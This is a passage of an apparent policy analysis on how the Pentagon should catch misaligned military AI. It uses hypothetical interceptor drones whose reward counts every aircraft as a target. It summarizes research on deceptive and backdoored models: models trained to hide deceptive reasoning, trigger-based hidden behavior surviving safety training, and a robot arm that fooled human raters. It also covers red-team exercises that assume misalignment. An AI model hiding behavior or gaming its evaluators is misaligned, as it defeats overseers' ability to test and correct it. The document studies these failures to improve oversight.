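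However, the same task is also missing from processes and standards that don't mention ethics. The old joint requirements process didn't assign it, and Military Standard 882E comes close only in optional tasks. Moving the problem to an engineering office would not make anyone responsible for it unless the task were also put in writing. The official who told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command was describing who answers for the drones' shots, but someone else should have reviewed the reward months earlier.

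The Pentagon's vocabulary may add to the confusion. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, quotes the CDAO lexicon's definition of "alignment", which concerns whether AI models "represent human preferences or values". An engineer might reasonably pass anything about values to an ethics adviser, but the definition also includes preferences, and a commander's wish that medical helicopters survive is a preference. The definition therefore covers Policy B better than one based on requirements would.

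The ethical principles do lack a pass mark, and CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report on testing military AI, recommends that the offices responsible for them work with engineers on measures that testers can use. But engineering has a similar gap, since the Pentagon has no standardized, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. The invented drone requirement does have a pass mark, and Policy B meets it.

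The claim about defect logs is the weakest. No public case shows a program leaving misaligned behavior out of its records because it was labeled an ethical concern, and the testing manual requires testers to record unexpected behavior for the systems it covers. A program could still treat the shootdowns as an ethical concern and never open a defect report, because Policy B may not count as a "failure" under the directive or as an incident under the June 2026 presidential memorandum.

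Treating misaligned behavior as an ethical matter probably helps for AI outside weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. Just Security finds it similarly unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. These problems arise because the directive covers only weapon systems. The ethical principles apply to all of the Pentagon's AI, so they are among the few checks on planning software, and dropping them could leave that software with even less oversight.

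How a unit uses a weapon can also exempt it from the senior review. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones seem able to carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that they attack only after an operator approves. A weapon like that can count as semi-autonomous, provided nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. The model that chooses which targets to suggest could have the same bad objective whether the weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

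The ethical principles rest on a memorandum, while Congress requires operational testing of major weapons programs by law. CNAS also points to three sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Two call for standard ways to assess AI models at the Pentagon and for testing standards before intelligence agencies buy AI. The third, section 1535, requires a senior Pentagon committee on governance policy for advanced AI, which is closer to an ethics program than to a testing requirement. A memorandum was enough to halve the staff of the operational test office. Putting a program's duties in statute protects it, and Congress can do that for ethics or for testing.

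### What verification has going for it

Verification produces results that people can act on, whereas an ethics adviser with the same concern would have to persuade someone to act. Once the Army requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 raids involve the fleet attacking a harmless aircraft, testers can fail the fleet and the contracting officer can refuse delivery. The engineers can log a defect and repeat the same trials after every retraining.

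Verification works very well for some faults. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Nobody disagreed about what the battery should have done, and engineers can trace an error like that through the code. The 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado by a Patriot battery was harder to prevent this way, because the battery followed its classification criteria, which were too broad.

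CNAS's alignment paper makes a more careful argument for treating misaligned behavior as an engineering problem. It recommends that national security agencies account for alignment when they buy, test and deploy AI, but keep it distinct from general reliability. One reason is that making a system more capable usually fixes unreliability but can make misalignment worse. If the drones missed half their targets, better guidance would help the base under Policy A, but under Policy B it would also bring down more helicopters. A wrong objective can also look right throughout testing, and a system pursuing one may make a long series of errors in the same direction, whereas ordinary mistakes are more likely to be scattered.

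On this argument, assigning Policy B to the reliability team would be a mistake, because the team would measure its hit rate, find it excellent and perhaps improve it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites a national commission on AI that called for an "entirely new type of T&E" to reduce unanticipated outcomes. So even people who want testers to handle the problem don't think the older methods are enough.

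A verification program can also create a bad incentive. Some language models write out reasoning that reveals an intention to deceive or to get around an instruction, and evaluators can use this as a warning. CNAS cautions that if the government penalizes models for such reasoning, developers may train them to stop writing it while the behavior continues. The acquisition rule would then be a misspecified objective, like the drone's, because contractors could satisfy it without correcting the behavior.

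### What the ethical label has going for it

Testers who check a system only against its specification cannot find a mistake in the specification. For example, if a specification mistakenly requires drones to destroy everything in a zone, a stricter pass mark or more trials would only strengthen the evidence that they do so.

Even a correct specification includes a choice that no test can make. Suppose the engineers repair the reward so that destroying an attacker earns 1 point, destroying a harmless aircraft costs *k* points, and each interceptor still costs 0.1. A drone sees an object that has a probability *p* of being an attacker. If one interceptor always destroys its target, firing earns on average

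*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) − 0.1

and holding fire earns nothing. Drones that maximize their score will therefore fire whenever

*p* > (*k* + 0.1) / (*k* + 1)

The penalty thus determines how sure the drones have to be before they shoot.

| Penalty for a harmless aircraft | How likely the object must be an attacker before the drones fire |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 19% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.1% |
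| 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the hypothetical raid, a penalty of 0.11 was enough to put Policy A ahead of Policy B. That penalty is bad because, under the formula, the drones would fire at an aircraft that was 80 percent likely to be harmless.

Testers can find out whether the fleet keeps to a 92 percent threshold, but not whether 92 percent is the right threshold. Raising it protects people in passing helicopters but lets more attackers through to the people on the base, and the helicopter's patients have no say in the Army's requirement. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk and "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but leaves someone to decide what counts as acceptable or sufficient.

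The ethical argument shows that someone entitled to make the decision must be responsible for it, but that does not have to be an ethics office. Under Standard 882E, an official already accepts the remaining risk in writing, which is a value judgment made inside an engineering process.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, draws on his experience to argue for human judgment. He describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement. He authorized his soldiers to fire, but they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos argues that AI "computes; it does not judge", and that more data will not solve the problem of reading a child's or a stranger's intentions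 in a street battle.

Ramos's example supports clear responsibility better than it supports human accuracy, since an experienced leader with good information still made the wrong decision. He accepts that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports. He also limits his argument to ground combat, and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in "structured airspace", where there is less clutter. The interceptors don't clearly fit this exception, because the Tornado was also flying in military airspace, and low-flying helicopters around a base make the sky more cluttered than Ramos has in mind.

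The ethical label can also be defended on practical grounds, because it brought in people who wouldn't normally read a test plan. A Secretary of Defense signed the principles. The Pentagon's AI center planned in 2020 to expand its ethics team, and the working council that followed included members from the General Counsel's office. How much difference the label made is partly guesswork. The 2012 directive had already formally given senior officials and lawyers a role in approving autonomous weapons, but a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The label's clearest addition was to cover AI outside weapons, which the directive left out. Its effect on funding is harder to establish.

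### A mistake in requirements and validation

The drones require several separate tasks, which people arguing over labels tend to treat as one. A responsible official has to decide how much danger to bystanders the base can accept. The Army has to write that decision as a requirement that covers everything in the sky. Engineers have to turn the requirement into a reward, and somebody has to check that the two match. Finally, users have to check whether the drones do what the base needs.

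Verification covers comparing the reward with the requirement and testing the drones against both. It can't cover the decision about danger or the check against the base's needs. On this view, Policy B is a mistake in requirements that validation should catch, and the Pentagon's AI guidebook classifies it in roughly the same way. A Defense Science Board task force (2024) describes testing as "a component of a systems engineering process", so testers should not be the only people looking for a bad requirement.

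This is the best account of Policy B. The fault began when someone wrote "objects" and meant "attackers", and the people best placed to notice that mistake are those who know what flies near the base. The account also covers the fleet that never fires. Hardly anyone would call that fleet unethical, and it would pass a review of risks to non-targets.

But validators can be fooled. CNAS's alignment paper describes a robot arm that was trained on human ratings to grasp objects. It instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp to the people watching the screen. They were judging the outcome, as validators do, and still rewarded the wrong behavior. A base commander who watched the drones only on a radar display that labeled every aircraft "hostile" could make the same error.

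A system can also learn the wrong goal when the requirement is good. In another experiment in the same paper, developers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. The requirement and the reward were both fine, and a validation test would have revealed the problem only if the coin was somewhere else. Drones that learned to attack anything low and fast would need a similar test, using a harmless aircraft that also flies low and fast.

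Treating misaligned behavior as a requirements matter can also hide a value judgment. An Army document that sets a threshold of 92 percent looks technical, and reviewers may not realize that someone has traded the safety of helicopter crews against that of the base. The requirement should give the reason for the figure and name the official who chose it.

### What each remedy would catch

The remedies would find different faults. The table adds an exercise in which testers assume the drones are misaligned and check whether anything stops them.

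| Remedy | Policy B | Drones that learned "low and fast" | Fleet that never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Yes, if it includes a claim about the reward | Only with evidence from harmless aircraft that fly low and fast | Yes |
| Operators working with developers | Probably | Possibly, if they see the training raids | Yes |
| Independent review of the reward | Yes | No, because the reward is right | Yes |
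| Independent review of the training data | Possibly, if the data records every aircraft as "object" | Yes, if reviewers compare how the two groups fly | Probably not |
| Exercise that assumes misalignment | Limits the damage without finding the cause | Limits the damage without finding the cause | No |
| Incident reporting | After the first shootdown or near miss | After the first shootdown or near miss | After the first raid |

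#### Assurance cases

Kapusta and colleagues propose that every AI program build a structured argument, backed by evidence, whose main claim is that a system used for its defined purpose will produce its "intended outcomes" at an acceptable level of risk, from development to disposal. Because the claim concerns outcomes, meeting the requirement doesn't prove it. The framework adapts Standard 882E's definitions but broadens "harm" to include damage to mission outcomes, so it would cover a fleet that never fires.

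The team starts by describing the mission need, then documents the system, including the rationale for its design, and divides the main claim into smaller ones. For the drones, the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the team would find under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement describes what the base needs | Review by the base commander and air traffic controllers | It counts every aircraft as a target |
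| The reward ranks outcomes as the commander would | Scores worked out for a range of possible raids | Destroying a helicopter earns a point |
| The trained drones keep to that ranking | Trials with traffic copied from local flight records | Four shootdowns in one raid |
| A supervisor can stop a wrong attack in time | Timed trials, with and without jamming | Depends on how fast the drones fire |

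Stakeholders must accept the case before the system counts as assured. The argument continues after fielding, when teams have to monitor the system, manage retraining as a change, and reassess after major changes or unexpected risks.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves the hardest decisions to each program. It sets no acceptable level of risk and assigns no roles, so a team could write a case without the claim about the reward, and nobody would be responsible for objecting. Kapusta and colleagues leave templates and a database of common AI hazards to future work. An entry in that database such as "the reward gives no value to bystanders" would probably do more for the drones than the rest of the framework, because it would reach teams that had never thought of the problem.

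#### The CNAS testing recommendations

Two of the eight recommendations in CNAS's March 2025 testing report apply most directly to a wrong objective. The report recommends placing operators with developers early in a program, when changes are cheap, and having program offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators as the mission develops. An operator involved in either process might well ask about helicopters.

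The CNAS proposal on contracts is useful but too narrow for this purpose. CNAS wants contractors to disclose their design techniques, particularly so that testers know which parts of a system contain AI, but a contractor could comply fully without disclosing the reward function. Adding the reward function to the required information would fix that.

Shared simulation tools could help or do harm. If the Pentagon gave every program a validated simulator with realistic civilian traffic, Policy B would fail testing in all of them. But if the shared simulator left out that traffic, every program would repeat the planners' mistake.

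CNAS also suggests that test ranges revise their safety rules, since crashes of uncrewed systems put fewer lives at risk than crashes of piloted ones. To test the interceptors, testers could fly cheap uncrewed targets that imitate the height, speed and route of a medical helicopter and let the drones actually attack them. This would expose both Policy B and the "low and fast" fleet without endangering anyone.

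Two more recommendations are less relevant here. Testable measures for the ethical principles would make reviews more consistent, but Policy B would still score better on a reliability measure based on the flawed requirement. Explaining the drones' tactics to operators could reveal the fault if the explanation covered why the drones chose a target. The last recommendation is to identify AI systems by the characteristics that make them hard to assure instead of by a definition of AI. This could bring planning software the extra scrutiny it now lacks.

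Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned at the report's launch that competition with China could result in too little testing, and that troops would then discover in battle that their systems did not work as intended (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

#### Reviewing the reward and the training data

For a system like the interceptors, reviewing the reward takes little work. A reviewer who doesn't work for the developer lists every possible outcome in the zone, calculates the score for each, and looks for any pair that the commander would rank differently. Policy B's reward fails on the first pair, since a destroyed helicopter scores the same as a destroyed attacker. The reviewer can then use the formula above to show the commander what level of certainty the drones would need before firing.

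The reviewer needs to examine the training data separately, because the reward alone would never reveal the risk of a "low and fast" rule. If the reviewer plotted the height and speed of every aircraft in the simulated raids and found all the attackers in one corner and everything harmless in another, that risk would be obvious.

Large language models are much harder to review. Their rewards may come from another trained model or from thousands of human ratings, so a reviewer can't read them as a short formula and would have to sample cases to see which ones score well. Testing the finished model can't replace this review because tests can miss hidden behavior. CNAS describes experiments in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behavior.

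Developers may refuse to hand over their training methods because competitors would value them. CNAS recommends work on cryptographic techniques that would let a company prove certain facts about its training to an outsider without revealing the rest. The Pentagon could then confirm that the supplier had used the reward it described. The proof wouldn't show that the reward was good, so somebody with permission to see the reward would still have to read it.

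#### Assuming that the drones are misaligned

CNAS also recommends exercises in which a red team (people playing the adversary) acts as a misaligned model would, to see whether the safeguards contain it. For the drones, testers could secretly order one to attack a harmless target and time how long the supervisor takes to stop it. They could do this without knowing anything about the reward. The exercise would also provide evidence on whether the fleet is operator-supervised, and therefore exempt from the senior review. It wouldn't help with a fleet that never fires, because a safeguard for stopping attacks can't make a drone fire.

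#### Incident reporting

Incident reports can't prevent the first shootdown of a helicopter, but they can help prevent later ones. Suppose 20 bases run Policy B, each faces raids at the same rate, and a harmless aircraft crosses each zone in one raid out of 50. If each base relied only on its own experience, it would wait about 50 raids on average for its first shootdown, and all 20 might have to shoot down an aircraft before discovering the problem. If the bases shared reports, the first shootdown at any of them would probably come within about three raids per base, and the other 19 could then ground their fleets.

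That works only if the people on the base report what happened without first having to decide whether the drones failed. The repository in the Senate committee's draft would allow this, because it covers unintended behavior and near misses as well as failures. The November counter-drone memo already requires officials to report delays and denials, with good reason, since a base without interceptors may lose people to an attack. But reports of wrongful shootdowns should go to the same place as reports of delays, because if the task force receives every report of a delay and none of a wrongful shootdown, the case for approving Policy B will look better than it is.
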